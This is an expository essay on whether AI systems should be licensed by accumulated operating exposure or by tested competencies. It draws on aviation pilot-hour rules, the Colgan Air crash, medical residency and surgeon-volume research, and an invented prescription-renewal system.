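# Should AI deployment be licensed by accumulated exposure or demonstrated competencies?

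## What a licence certifies and what can serve as evidence

Licensing is how a public authority decides who may do work that can harm other people when it goes wrong. Pilots, doctors, lawyers and commercial drivers need a licence, and they usually get one by presenting a mix of evidence: a degree, an exam result, a period of supervised work, a total of hours or cases. AI systems have begun to do some of the same work, including driving taxis and renewing prescriptions. Somebody has to decide what evidence is enough before such a system works without a human checking each decision.

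A licensing authority can require a certain amount of accumulated exposure, measured by the number of hours, miles, cases or patients a person or system has handled. Or it can test for competencies, which are defined abilities that an assessor can judge by watching someone perform a task like the real one. Licensing for humans often combines the two, so people seldom have to ask what each contributes. The question is harder to avoid with AI, because developers can test software in minutes and have thousands of copies working at once.

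### A permission with a prediction behind it

The US *Administrative Procedure Act*, which governs how federal agencies make decisions, defines a licence broadly as any agency permit, certificate, approval, registration or "other form of permission". Licensing under the Act covers renewal, suspension and revocation as well as the initial grant, along with any limits and conditions the agency attaches. Before revoking a licence, an agency must give the holder written notice of the facts and a chance to comply, unless the holder acted wilfully or public health, interest or safety requires faster action.

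*Frequently asked questions about data on certifications and licenses* (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2017) distinguishes occupational licences from certifications and educational certificates. A government agency grants a licence, which lasts for a limited time and gives the holder legal authority to work in the occupation. A certification also expires, but a private body awards it based on an examination, and it gives no such authority. An educational certificate records that someone finished a course and does not expire. The bureau mentions work experience only as one of the criteria an agency may apply before granting a licence.

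A degree records what someone has achieved, however much they later forget, whereas a licence rests on a prediction. The authority that licenses a doctor expects her to treat patients acceptably from now on, and it can withdraw the licence if she does not. The prediction holds only within the licence's scope, meaning the tasks, places, users and degree of independence it covers. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing autonomous robots, gives the example of a robot that is able to hand out medication but is not thereby authorised to do so in a clinic. Similarly, a machine that runs a warehouse by itself is not automatically entitled to the same independence in a care home. The paper also argues that the burden of evidence should rise with autonomy, since a system that acts unobserved for long periods can do more harm before anyone steps in.

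A licence is weaker evidence of how well someone will practise than people tend to assume. In *The Role of Licensure Tests*, Kane (2005), then research director of the body that produces US bar examinations, describes the aim of licensing as protecting the public from unnecessary risk. Licensing does not guarantee excellent service or rank anyone. Kane doubts that examination scores can forecast how well a given lawyer will do, partly because nobody has a good measure of the quality of legal work across a whole profession. Candidates who fail also never practise, so nobody can compare them with those who pass. This second obstacle is weaker for AI, because a developer can run a failing system alongside doctors, without acting on its output, and see how it would have done. The examination does support the inference that someone who lacks the critical competencies will probably practise badly,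 but not that someone who has them will practise well. In Kane's example, a lawyer who is ignorant of contract law puts clients at risk, but knowing it does not make a lawyer a good negotiator.

Product approval attaches to a product and its stated use, whereas an occupational licence attaches to whoever does the job. *The Clinician's Veto* (2026), a paper on AI prescribing, notes that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves drugs and devices, including medical software, but does not regulate the practice of medicine. Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, count more than 1,000 AI tools that the FDA has cleared as devices, mostly for narrow tasks. They think this approach works less well once a single general model can do many kinds of task, and they would license such systems much as states license clinicians. A summary from Penn LDI, a health-policy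 institute at the University of Pennsylvania, adds a more practical problem, which is that it is unclear who is responsible for the result when one company builds the model, another tunes it and a third extends it with plug-ins. The distinction between approval and licensing is not sharp, though, since the Act counts "approval" as a form of license.

### Practice, sample and screen

A rule might require a thousand hours of experience because the hours make the applicant better, because they give the assessor evidence about the applicant, or because they keep some people out. The reason matters because the same thousand hours can serve one purpose well and another hardly at all.

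The most familiar argument for counting exposure is that people improve with practice. A surgeon should be better on her two-hundredth operation than on her tenth. *Work based assessment* (Norcini, 2003), a survey of ways to judge working doctors, refers to a large body of research that associates higher volume with better care. This association does not prove that practice improves care, because good surgeons may also attract more patients. There is a similar dispute about whether more flight hours make a better pilot.

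Exposure can also serve as a sample. Each flight or patient is an observation, and with enough observations an assessor can estimate how often failures occur, even if the applicant never improves. But someone has to record how each case turned out, because a logbook that holds only totals can't support such an estimate. Norcini objects to counting a doctor's procedures because the count gives no assurance that the doctor did them properly.

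A sample also has to be larger than common sense suggests. Kane reports that the US National Board of Medical Examiners tried to grade medical students at the bedside with real patients. After three years, the board found that when two observers each rated the same student in a different situation, they agreed no more often than they would by chance. Some of the disagreement came from the graders, but much of it came from the students. People do well on one task and badly on a closely related one, which testing specialists call task specificity, and the only way to average this out is to watch many performances. This counts against short practical tests as much as it favours long records. Long records have their own bias. Supervisors tend to keep apprentices away from the most dangerous work, so the record is thinnest where a mistake would do the most harm.

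Exposure can also screen out unfit candidates. Kane describes the character checks for new lawyers as a screen meant to catch people who have committed a felony or lied about something important, not to find people of unusual virtue. Examinations can also serve as a screen. *Medical Council of Canada Qualifying Examinations and performance in future practice* describes medical licensing examinations as a way to protect the public from practitioners without adequate knowledge and skills. Requiring years of experience is a cruder screen because it excludes people who have a serious accident or are dismissed before reaching the total, but also people who run out of money, which has nothing to do with fitness.

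Only some of this carries over to software. Developers adjust a model's internal numbers during training, and those numbers usually don't change in ordinary use, so handling more cases doesn't make the system better at the job unless someone retrains it on the results. Experience as practice therefore comes from the developer's work, and an operating total is a poor measure of it. Experience as a sample carries over much more directly, and identical copies can all add to the same total. Any screening effect probably applies to the company, because a firm with a bad product may run out of money or give up before it reaches the required number.

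### Miller's four levels of assessment

Medical educators have a standard way to describe how close a test comes to the job. Miller (1990), in *The assessment of clinical skills/competence/performance*, proposed a pyramid with four levels, which Norcini lists from the bottom up as "knows", "knows how", "shows how" and "does". A doctor who "knows" can state the facts, and one who "knows how" can apply them, for instance by working out a treatment plan on paper. "Shows how" means performing in a simulated or artificial setting, and "does" means performing in ordinary practice.

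A written examination tests the lower two levels. Multiple-choice questions about drug interactions test "knows", while questions that describe a patient and ask what to do next test "knows how". Most bar examination questions also test "knows how", since candidates have to apply legal principles to a set of facts. A simulator check, in which a pilot handles an engine failure in a replica cockpit, tests "shows how".

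A supervised record ranks somewhat below "does", Miller's top level, even though the patients or passengers are real. *The ASK-SEAT*, a paper on a rating scale for medical students, quotes Miller's description of that level: "functioning independently in a clinical practice". A trainee with a senior doctor beside her is not independent. Norcini likewise holds that observation counts as work-based only if it is routine or covert, because otherwise it becomes a test again. How far below "does" the record ranks depends on how much the supervisor intervenes.

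Norcini describes the view that evidence from higher up the pyramid is better as a "sensible but still unproved assumption". He also explains why evidence from the top is hard to use. Patients' outcomes depend on a whole team, so it is difficult to credit or blame one doctor. Some doctors see sicker patients or a different mix of diseases, and statistical adjustment only partly corrects for this. Only common conditions provide enough cases. Researchers often measure one level below the top instead. *Exploring the activities and outcomes of digital teaching and learning*, a review of studies on teaching practical skills in health and social care, found 42 that measured "shows how" and none that measured "does".

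### Some terms for AI systems

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) gives working definitions for most of the terms used here. A model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs such as predictions or text, and most current models learn how to do this from data. A version is one fixed state of a model and the software around it, so an update makes a new version. An agent is an AI system that uses tools and takes actions to pursue a goal with little or no human oversight. A benchmark is a standard test on a fixed set of tasks, which developers use to compare systems.

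A system's operational domain is the set of conditions in which its makers intend it to work. For driverless cars, the *California Code of Regulations* gives geographic area, type of road, speed range and weather as examples. For a medical system, the equivalents would be particular drugs and patients.

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It can draw on both accumulated exposure and test results. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists field data as admissible evidence, along with experiments, expert judgement and formal methods. It also warns that the method was developed in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where, unlike with current AI systems, designs stay stable and engineers know how things fail.

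### The two positions

Hospitals already use both exposure and demonstrated competence to judge trainees. *Tips for teaching procedural skills* mentions that teachers sometimes count the procedures a trainee has done, for example in bronchoscopy (passing a camera into the lungs), and sometimes use a formal, observed assessment.

One argument for assessing competencies is that they can be written down. ACGME's *Competency-Based Medical Education* (2025), a primer from the body that accredits US residency programmes, repeats a principle from the 1970s that competencies should derive from the role, describe behaviour, and be public, so everyone, including patients, can know the standard. An hours requirement doesn't describe what a trainee must be able to do. Trainees learn at different rates, so two with the same total can differ widely in skill, and ACGME complains that time is "too often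 used as a proxy for competence". Examiners can also choose which problems to test. Kane quotes the view that tests should lean towards problems that are "uncommon but harmful if missed", which may not come up even once in thousands of ordinary hours. With software, examiners can also simulate a disaster a hundred times without hurting anyone.

Assessing competency still takes more than a single exam. ACGME wants repeated observation throughout training, much of it on the job. The claim is only that elapsed time should not decide whether to grant a licence.

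The case for exposure is that examiners can only test for situations somebody has thought of. Bengio and colleagues describe "open-ended domains", settings with so many possible situations that developers cannot anticipate and test them all. They also report an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. Medical teachers face a similar problem with trainees. *Entrustment Decision Making*, a paper that proposes adding a fifth level, "trusted", to the top of Miller's pyramid, argues that before teachers let a trainee work alone, they must have seen her do the task well and also judge that she has enough experience to cope with the unexpected.

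Kane's article is mostly a defence of competency tests, but he concedes that evaluating performance in practice directly would probably be the preferred approach if examiners could do it. He rejects it for law because legal work is too varied, slow and hard to score. He expects it to succeed where the work is narrow and uniform, such as operating one kind of equipment. Many proposed AI deployments are more like operating equipment than practising law, and software can log every case it handles. The professions' reasons for adopting examinations may therefore apply only weakly to a system with one small job, though they apply in full to a general-purpose agent.

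In practice, supporters of the two positions worry about different failures. People who fear a rare but well-known emergency will want a test, because the test can include it, while people who fear a problem nobody has imagined will want a record of use. Unlike testing, building up that record requires using the system on real people, which puts them at risk.

### An invented example: a system that renews prescriptions

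Suppose a company has a system that renews prescriptions for adults with stable high blood pressure. The system reads the patient's file, asks a few questions, and either renews the drug or refers the patient to a doctor. The company wants to stop having a doctor sign each renewal.

An advocate of competencies would list what a system that renews blood pressure prescriptions must do. It must notice that a patient has become pregnant, since some common blood pressure drugs can harm a fetus. It must also spot a dangerous combination with a new medicine, refuse to renew when the last kidney test is too old, and hand over to a doctor when the patient mentions fainting. For each item, clinicians from outside the company would write several hundred simulated cases, many of them rare and difficult, and set the pass mark before seeing any results. These tests assess the "shows how" level of Miller's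 pyramid, which is performance under test conditions. The licence would name the version that passed.

An advocate of exposure would use the system on real patients while the doctor still signed each renewal. For the first several thousand renewals, the doctor would check each decision and record every correction, and someone would follow the patients for months to see who ended up in hospital. The system would then face cases as they actually occur. One patient misspells the name of his drug, another has her daughter answer the questions, and a pharmacy's computer sends the dose in the wrong unit. The clinicians who wrote the simulated patients might have anticipated the daughter, but probably not the pharmacy's error.

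The record could mislead too. Most people who take these drugs are past childbearing age, so several thousand renewals might include very few or no pregnancies. A low number of corrections could mean that the system is good, or that the doctor has stopped reading closely, a tendency Bengio and colleagues list as automation bias. If pharmacists catch some errors without reporting them, the hospital figures will make the software look more accurate than it is, which is Norcini's problem of attribution again.

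Then the company adds diabetes drugs. The competency advocate has to write new tests, and the exposure advocate has to start a new count, at least for those patients.

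## Whether more hours make a better pilot or doctor

People who want a minimum number of hours usually assume that time on the job is practice that builds skill, that the work is similar enough to the licensed work for the skill to carry over, and that nobody can measure the skill well enough to do without counting hours. Hours are good evidence of ability only if all three assumptions are roughly true, though a minimum might still be worth requiring as a sample or a screen.

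Aviation and medicine are good tests of whether more hours help, because regulators in the two fields imposed changes in opposite directions. After a crash in 2009, the United States raised the hours a new airline pilot needs from about 250 to 1,500. In 2003, ACGME, which accredits American residency programmes, cut the hours that trainee doctors may work. This evidence is about people and does not show whether an AI system learns anything from operating.

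### The Colgan Air crash

On the night of 12 February 2009, the crew of a Q400 turboprop belonging to Colgan Air, a regional airline, let the aircraft get too slow while approaching Buffalo, New York. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Loss of Control on Approach* (2010) reconstructs what followed from the flight recorders. At 131 knots the stick shaker began vibrating the control column to warn that the wing was about to stall, meaning that it would meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. A pilot should respond by lowering the nose and adding power. The captain added power but pulled back on the column, and the nose rose. The aircraft stalled, rolled from side to side and hit a house less than thirty seconds after the warning, killing all 49 people on board and one person on the ground. According to AIN's *NTSB* (2010), a trade-press account of the findings,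 the board attributed the stall to the captain's inappropriate response to the stick shaker.

The crash became the main argument for requiring 1,500 hours, but both pilots already had more than that. NTSB took these figures from the airline's and the government's records:

| | Captain | First officer |
|---|---|---|
| Total hours when Colgan hired them | 618 | 1,470 |
| Total hours at the crash | 3,379 | 2,244 |
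| Hours on the Q400 | 111 | 774 |
| Hours in real instrument conditions before Colgan | 38 | 6 |
| Hours in the 90 days before the crash | 116 | 163 |
| Government flight tests failed | 4 | 1 |

The captain's recorded hours on the Q400 can't be right, because they total less than the 116 hours he had supposedly flown in the previous 90 days, and there is no record of his flying any other aircraft in that time. Colgan could not explain the discrepancy.

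His record counts against the view that more hours cure a pilot's weaknesses. Between 1991 and 2007 he failed his first attempt at four flight tests set by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), including the one for the airline transport certificate, the highest grade of pilot licence. In 2006 he also failed a routine check at Colgan, in areas including landings, rejected take-offs and general judgement. Each time he had more training and passed within six weeks. He told Colgan about only one of the three failures before his job application. FAA's *Colgan Findings* (2022) lists the board's findings, including that he had not built a good foundation in instrument flying early in his career and that his weaknesses in basic aircraft control continued.

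Supporters of the rule can fairly reply that if it had existed in 2005, Colgan could not have hired him with 618 hours. He would have had to fly another 900 hours elsewhere first, and might have improved or given up. But he then flew more than 2,700 hours at Colgan, the first two years beside a captain, and still had the weakness. Another 900 hours in light aircraft, mostly without an instructor, seems less likely to have corrected it than his time at Colgan.

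The case also shows a weakness in testing. Examiners repeatedly caught the pilot's problem, but he passed a retest each time. If a candidate can retake a test as often as he likes and failures have no further consequence, a pass mainly shows how well he flies on a good day, soon after extra coaching.

The first officer's case shows why the type of flying matters. She had done most of her early flying around Phoenix, Arizona. A few minutes before the crash, she told the captain that she had never seen icing before she joined Colgan, and that she had spent more time in ice on her first day of supervised airline flying than in her whole career until then. Under the later rule, she would have been 30 hours short when Colgan hired her. A busy flying instructor can make that up in a couple of weeks, but she would not have encountered ice by flying those hours over the desert.

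The first officer had taught or performed between 600 and 1,000 recoveries from the edge of a stall as an instructor on the Piper Archer, a light trainer. When she demonstrated one, she would raise the flaps herself. Colgan taught recovery on the Q400 as a joint manoeuvre in which the pilot flying calls for each change of flap. During the accident she raised the flaps and then told the captain. Nobody can know why, but it looks like a habit from the Archer. If so, hundreds of repetitions had prepared her to do the wrong thing, because raising the flaps makes a wing stall at a higher speed.

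### The 1,500-hour rule and its exceptions

Congress passed the Airline Safety and FAA Extension Act in 2010, and the FAA implemented it by regulation in July 2013. Until then, airlines could hire first officers with only a commercial pilot certificate. Regional airlines commonly hired people with as little as 250 hours, according to Perkinson (2026) in *How the 1,500-Hour Rule Transformed Airline Safety*, a history written for the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the largest US pilots' union. Under the FAA's *Pilot Certification and Qualification Requirements for Air Carrier Operations*, a first officer needs a rating for the aircraft type and an airline transport certificate, which requires 1,500 hours and a minimum age of 23. AviationPros' *FAA Boosts Aviation Safety with New Pilot Qualification Standards* adds that applicants must complete a new FAA-approved training course and fly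 1,000 hours as an airline co-pilot before becoming captains.

The 1,500 hours must include 500 of cross-country flying, 250 in command, 100 at night, 75 on instruments and 50 in aircraft with more than one engine. A single flight can count towards several of these requirements. Even if a pilot met each one on separate flights, more than 500 hours would remain for almost any kind of flying in almost any aircraft.

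Some pilots can get a restricted certificate with fewer hours: 750 for military pilots, 1,000 for graduates of an approved four-year aviation degree, and 1,250 for graduates of an approved two-year degree. They must be at least 21. The Act also lets the FAA give credit for academic courses if it decides that a course would improve safety more than requiring the full hours. In other countries, airlines hire first officers with far fewer hours through routes such as the multi-crew pilot licence, which is based on assessed competencies.

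These reductions in required hours are hard to reconcile with the view that hours alone make the pilot. Congress and the FAA in effect counted a four-year aviation degree as 500 hours of flying and military training as 750. That makes sense if good instruction teaches more per hour than flying alone, which is likely. But then the type of hour matters more than the number, and yet a thousand hours of the best available instruction at an airline's own school earns no reduction. The round figures look more like the result of bargaining than of measurement.

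### Hours and performance in airline training

In the Pilot Source Studies, aviation academics examined whether new airline pilots with more flight hours do better. They collected records from regional airlines and compared each recruit's background with how many extra training sessions the recruit needed and whether he or she finished the airline's course.

The first round, in 2010, covered 2,156 pilots whom six airlines had hired between 2005 and 2009, before the rule. Pilots who arrived with between 500 and 1,000 hours did best, as did those with instructor certificates and degrees from accredited aviation programmes. The *2015 Pilot Source Study* summarises a second round, which industry and university members commissioned and which covered 4,024 pilots from seven other airlines. This time the best group had between 1,001 and 1,500 hours. Nearly all the findings about pilots' backgrounds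 were the same in both rounds except the hours, so the best number of hours is probably not very stable.

The third round, *Pilot Source Study 2015* (Smith, Bjerke and colleagues, 2016), looked at pilots hired after the law had passed. Those with 1,500 hours or fewer needed less extra help both in their first supervised airline flights and in later refresher training. Recent graduates and pilots from another scheduled airline also needed less. A 2018 round had similar results. *Mind the Gap*, a Regional Airline Association publication, quotes Smith as saying that pilots hired within five years of graduating were more likely to complete training and needed fewer extra sessions. Pilots who had entered at 750 or 1,000 hours, through the military and university exceptions, also did better.

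Another study, at a single regional airline, compared 232 pilots hired between 2005 and 2008 with 184 hired in roughly the first fifteen months after the rule took effect. The later group had many more hours on average but was more likely to need additional training.

An applicant's hours partly reflect who the applicant is, so these results don't show that more flying makes pilots worse. An airline that accepts someone with 800 hours has usually seen something else it likes, such as a good degree or military training, while a regional airline applicant with 4,000 hours may have been away from formal training for years or failed to get a better job. The airline with 232 and 184 recruits also hired the two groups in different labour markets, and may have been choosing from a weaker pool in 2013. The universities involved also have an interest in the outcome, since their graduates benefit from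 the lower hours requirement.

Training performance is also an imperfect measure of safety, since someone who needs two extra simulator sessions may become an excellent captain. Still, if another 500 or 1,000 hours of general flying built much airline skill, pilots with those hours should do better when they start learning to fly an airliner, and in thousands of records they don't. In the first round, the pilots with under 500 hours were not the best group, so the early hours may well help, but the benefit seems to stop somewhere before 1,500 hours.

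### Hours and accidents

Research on accidents supports the rule more, although most of it concerns other kinds of pilot. The Flight Safety Foundation, an aviation safety non-profit, says earlier studies of experience and performance conflict, with some finding a large effect and others almost none. Many of the studies included private pilots, some with fewer than 100 hours, from whom we can learn little about airline crews.

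Simple accident counts are misleading. Craig's well-known book *The Killing Zone* (2001) warned private pilots that fatal accidents cluster between about 50 and 350 hours. But many private pilots have that number of hours, so a cluster would appear even if the danger were the same at every level. In *Predicting Accident Rates From General Aviation Pilot Total Flight Hours*, Knecht (2015) instead divided accidents by the number of pilots at each level of experience. His models suggest the risk stays fairly high until well past 2,000 hours and then levels off.

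*Age, Flight Experience, and Risk of Crash Involvement in a Cohort of Professional Pilots* (Li et al., 2003) followed 3,306 commuter and air-taxi pilots for about ten years. Those who started with 5,000 to 9,999 hours had less than half the crash risk of those who started with fewer than 5,000. Beyond 10,000 hours, more experience made no visible difference.

Total hours do seem to predict accidents, at least up to several thousand. Some of this is surely practice, and some is screening, since the pilots who last to 8,000 hours would look safer even if none of them had learnt anything. The difference matters little to a licensing authority that only wants safer pilots on average, but it matters a lot to one that expects more flying to make each pilot safer. Neither study shows anything special about 1,500 hours. If the aim were to reach the point where accident risk levels off, the minimum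 would have to be several times higher, and airlines would have too few pilots to hire.

### The argument over the rule

Pilots' unions and the families of those who died on the Colgan flight are the rule's main defenders. The families lobbied Congress for it and have since opposed attempts to weaken it. Perkinson, making the union's case, says that nearly 1,100 people died in US airline accidents in the twenty years before the rule, and that the fatality rate between 2010 and 2024 was 99.8 per cent lower. He acknowledges two accidents in 2025 but thinks the difference remains overwhelming.

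The 1,500-hour rule can't explain most of the fall in deaths. It took effect in 2013, but the comparison starts in 2010. The same law also brought in better pilot records, tighter limits on duty time, training in recovering from stalls and other upsets, and formal safety management at airlines. Many of the earlier deaths had nothing to do with inexperienced pilots, such as the 230 on TWA Flight 800, whose fuel tank exploded in 1996. Inexperience is not an obvious common factor even in the four regional crashes that Perkinson lists as leading to the rule. In one of them, a Comair crew took off from the wrong runway in Kentucky in 2006, and each pilot had more than 4,000 hours. FLYING's *Senate Amendment Could Alter 1500-Hour Pilot Rule*, about Senator John Thune's attempt to let more training count towards the 1,500 hours, also mentions experts who doubt that the rule alone explains the safety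 record.

A better argument for the rule concerns who should bear the risk of learning. Perkinson quotes the union's president, Jason Ambrosi, as saying that passengers shouldn't have to put up with on-the-job training in an airliner. A pilot who makes her early mistakes while towing banners endangers fewer people than one who makes them with seventy passengers aboard. This holds even if hours are a poor measure of skill. But it assumes that pilots would make the same mistakes in both jobs, and the Colgan first officer's experience with icing suggests that some arise only in the airline job.

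The regional airlines object mainly to the kinds of flying that count toward the required hours. RAA complains that pilots can build their hours in simple aircraft or even hot-air balloons, which it says adds nothing to the skills an airline needs, and that pilots' skills fade between finishing training and reaching the total. The second complaint fits the Pilot Source results on recent graduates quite well. RAA also often quotes a 2010 statement in which the union, ALPA, agreed that the public deserved something more sophisticated than a blanket move to 1,500 hours.

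Both sides have money at stake. A high hours minimum keeps pilots scarce, which helps the union's members, and a low one gives regional airlines more people to hire. *Aviation Workforce* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors, found that average first-year pay for first officers at twelve regional airlines rose from about $52 an hour in 2021 to about $93 in 2024, after adjusting for inflation. The auditors attributed the rise to competition for pilots after the pandemic, when larger airlines hired away the regionals' captains. Regional airlines could find first officers with enough hours at the time, but not enough captains, so the minimum for new first officers was not the tightest limit.

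In 2022, Republic Airways, a regional airline, asked the FAA to let graduates of its own academy start at 750 hours, as military pilots do. According to AVweb's *FAA Denies Republic Airways 1,500-Hour Exemption Petition*, Republic argued that its programme was safer than the military route. The FAA refused, saying that the two were not comparable, that the exemption would harm safety, and that it was the wrong way to solve hiring problems. The petition was the most direct chance so far to try demonstrated competence in place of hours at an American airline, and a closely monitored trial might have settled part of the question.

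Republic's former chief executive, Bryan Bedford, now runs the FAA. At his confirmation hearing in June 2025, he would not commit to keeping the rule (Bloomberg Government, *FAA Nominee Leaves Door Open to Pilot Rule Training Changes*, 2025). In December 2025, he told the Senate that he supported the rule in combination with structured training.

The rule is still in force in 2026. In July the FAA published guidance on a programme that Congress had ordered two years earlier, in which airlines give pilots seeking a restricted certificate extra training and assessment before the normal airline course. FAA's *Enhanced Qualification Program* (2026) starts with an assessment of each pilot, sets a pass mark of 80 per cent on written tests and requires airlines to check that their instructors grade consistently. For now, this demonstrated competence does not replace any of the required hours, and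 completing the programme does not shorten the airline's own course, even where the tasks are identical. Airlines with an approved advanced training programme may ask for alternatives to the hours requirement, but separate rules already allowed that.

### Doctors who trained on fewer hours

American residents, who are doctors training in hospitals after medical school, used to work 100 hours a week or more. In 2003 ACGME capped the week at an average of 80 hours. It also limited a single shift to 24 hours, with up to six more for certain duties, as *The impact of shortening shifts of physicians during their residency* describes. In 2011 it limited some residents to 16-hour shifts, but it later withdrew that rule. European law went further, limiting the hospital work week to 48 hours from 2009. Many senior doctors predicted that doctors trained under the shorter hours would be less capable.

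Most of the research that followed examined what happens to patients while residents are still training. *Overwork among resident physicians*, a paper on Japanese doctors, cites two large American comparisons, in surgery and internal medicine, in which patients did about equally well whether or not residents had strict limits on shift length. According to the paper, these comparisons may have been too small to detect a change in deaths. *Effects of the reduction of surgical residents' work hours* reviewed 24 papers on the American limits. Ten compared how much residents operated before and after the limits, and only five examined patient care. Results like these can't settle whether the lost hours matter later, because residents have a supervisor to catch mistakes, and being less tired may make up for having less experience.

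Jena and colleagues (2019) tested the later effect directly in *Association of residency work hour reform with long term quality and costs of care of US physicians* (BMJ). They used data on about 486,000 hospital admissions of older Americans between 2000 and 2012 to study the patients of internists in their first year of independent practice. Internists who finished residency after 2006 had trained entirely under the new limits, while those who finished earlier had trained under them for only part of their residency or not at all.

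Hospital care was improving over the same years for other reasons, so simply comparing the two groups would have made the later one look better than it was. The researchers therefore also tracked internists in their tenth year of practice, all of whom had trained under the old system. Deaths within 30 days fell from 10.6 to 9.6 per cent among patients of first-year internists, and from 11.2 to 10.6 per cent among patients of tenth-year internists. After adjustment for differences between patients, the two improvements differed by about a tenth of a percentage point, which is small enough to be due to chance. Readmissions and costs did not differ either.

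This result is evidence against the value of more hours, but only at the top of the range. A resident who works 80 hours a week for 48 weeks a year still has about 11,500 hours after three years, far more than any new airline pilot. Losing the last few thousand may make little difference to someone who already has that many. Compliance was also uneven, so hours fell by less than the official cut. The doctors were all internists, and the result may not apply to surgeons. A surgeon who spends fewer nights in hospital could miss operations, and she can't make up for that by reading.

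### Total hours, relevant cases and recent practice

Surgeons' experience is usually measured by how often they perform a particular operation, rather than by hours. Birkmeyer and colleagues (2003), in *Surgeon Volume and Operative Mortality in the United States*, studied about 474,000 Medicare patients who had one of eight major heart, blood vessel or cancer operations. For all eight, patients were more likely to die if their surgeon seldom did that operation. The odds of death with a low-volume surgeon were about a quarter higher for lung removal, and more than three and a half times as high for removal of part of the pancreas.

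The researchers counted how many operations of one kind each surgeon did per year, so their measure combines relevance with recency. A surgeon who has done hernia repairs for thirty years but only one pancreas operation last year counts as low-volume for the pancreas. Surgeons may be busy because they are good, and busy surgeons may also work in better hospitals. The researchers found that the surgeon's own volume accounted for about half of the apparent advantage of busy hospitals in pancreas surgery, and for less in lung surgery, where the rest of the hospital's care seems to matter more.

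Years in practice are a much worse guide to the quality of a doctor's care. *The Relationship between Clinical Experience and Quality of Health Care* (Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai, 2005) reviewed 62 evaluations of doctors with different lengths of experience. In more than half, the doctors with more years did worse on every measure. In only one did they do better on every measure. Many of these evaluations tested knowledge or adherence to current guidelines, which favours recent graduates, so they probably understate what older doctors have learnt. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that doctors keep improving with experience.

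*Physician age and outcomes in elderly patients in hospital in the US* (Tsugawa et al., 2017) came closer to separating the effect of a long career from that of recent work. Among patients of hospital doctors under 40, 10.8 per cent died within 30 days, compared with 12.1 per cent for doctors aged 60 or over. But age made no difference among doctors who treated large numbers of patients, so older doctors who keep busy seem to stay about as good as younger ones.

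The amount of similar work a doctor has done recently predicts patients' outcomes better than a lifetime total does. A total is most informative early in a career, when the difference between 50 hours and 500 is large, and in flying perhaps for a few thousand hours after that. The evidence on recency is thinner for pilots and comes mostly from how recent graduates do in training.

"The same kind" has to mean the same task, though, not just the same job. The Colgan captain had flown more than 100 hours in the right aircraft in the previous three months. Almost none of that can have been practice at recovering from a stall, because airline crews try to avoid stalls. A simulator could have provided that practice in an afternoon, but no realistic number of ordinary flights would have.

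### Measuring skill directly

The remaining argument for counting hours is that nobody has a better way to measure skill. Birkmeyer and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Surgical Skill and Complication Rates after Bariatric Surgery*. Twenty surgeons in Michigan each sent in one video of themselves performing a gastric bypass, an operation for severe obesity. At least ten other surgeons, who didn't know who was operating, rated each video from 1 to 5. The researchers compared the ratings with the outcomes of more than 10,000 patients in a state registry.

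The surgeons' average ratings ranged from 2.6 to 4.8. Complications followed 14.5 per cent of operations by the lowest-rated quarter of surgeons and 5.2 per cent of those by the highest-rated quarter. Deaths were rare in both groups but about five times as common in the lowest-rated group. The better-rated surgeons also did the operation more often, which fits the earlier work on volume, but they had not been in practice longer.

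One video per surgeon is a very small sample, especially since each surgeon chose which one to send. It still worked better than the medical examiners' bedside tests, probably because there were at least ten raters and they watched the operation whose results they were trying to predict. A quarter of twenty surgeons is only five people, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. But complications differed by nearly three to one, and most hour requirements aren't backed by a difference that large.

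Supervisors' ratings also show that completing a training programme doesn't guarantee competence in every core operation. *Readiness of US General Surgery Residents for Independent Practice* (George et al., 2017) analysed more than 10,000 ratings that 444 senior surgeons gave 536 residents immediately after operating with them. In the core operations of general surgery, supervisors rated 12 per cent of first-year residents' performances as ready for practice or better, compared with 77 per cent of final-year residents' performances. The researchers estimated that a typical resident in the last week of training had about a 90 per cent chance of being rated competent on an average core operation, and a less than 80 per cent chance on the harder ones.

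Practice clearly builds skill here, and the improvement over five years is large. But these residents were about to qualify on roughly the same schedule, with hundreds of operations logged, and some were not ready for work their certificates would soon allow. This is one reason some educators want the length of residency to vary with the trainee.

The same supervisors also recorded how much they had helped. In the last six months of training, residents did the five most common core operations without active help only a third of the time. Some residents may have needed the help, while others may have had supervisors who preferred to do more of the operation themselves. Neither the logbook nor the rating can fully separate these explanations.

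## How airlines define and assess pilot competencies

Airlines and their regulators have spent about twenty years building an alternative to counting hours. The best-known part of it, evidence-based training (EBT), changed the simulator sessions that working airline pilots attend every year. In those sessions, pilots used to repeat a fixed list of manoeuvres while an examiner checked that they stayed within numerical limits. *Competency-Based Training and Assessment (CBTA) Expansion within the Aviation System*, a white paper from IATA, the airlines' trade association, describes EBT as applying only to this recurrent training. EBT did not abolish flight hours for a first licence.

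Pilots taking an EBT session already have a licence, a rating for the aircraft and often thousands of hours of flying. We can therefore learn something from EBT about how to keep checking experienced people. But EBT did not test whether competency tests can replace experience, as they would if an untried AI system were licensed on tests alone.

### A licence with fewer hours in the air

The multi-crew pilot licence, introduced in 2006, did reduce the time trainees must spend flying real aircraft. ICAO, the UN agency that sets international aviation standards, designed it for people who want to train directly as airline co-pilots. ICAO's *Personnel Licensing* (2022) requires at least 240 hours for this licence, more than the 200 for an ordinary commercial licence, or 150 on an approved course. But most of the 240 hours can take place in a simulator, while nearly all the hours for the ordinary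 licence must be in an aircraft.

After twenty years, there is little public evidence on how well these pilots perform. There doesn't seem to be a published comparison of thousands of recruits from both routes, on the scale of the Pilot Source Studies. Airlines have kept hiring these pilots, which suggests the airlines are satisfied. But an airline usually picks these cadets before their training begins and then teaches them its own procedures, so good results could come from the selection or the teaching as much as from the licence.

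The licence also allows its holder to fly an airliner only as co-pilot, next to a captain who has far more experience and can take over. This makes it a reasonable precedent for letting a competent novice start supervised work early, but a poor one for unsupervised work.

### Choosing what to train

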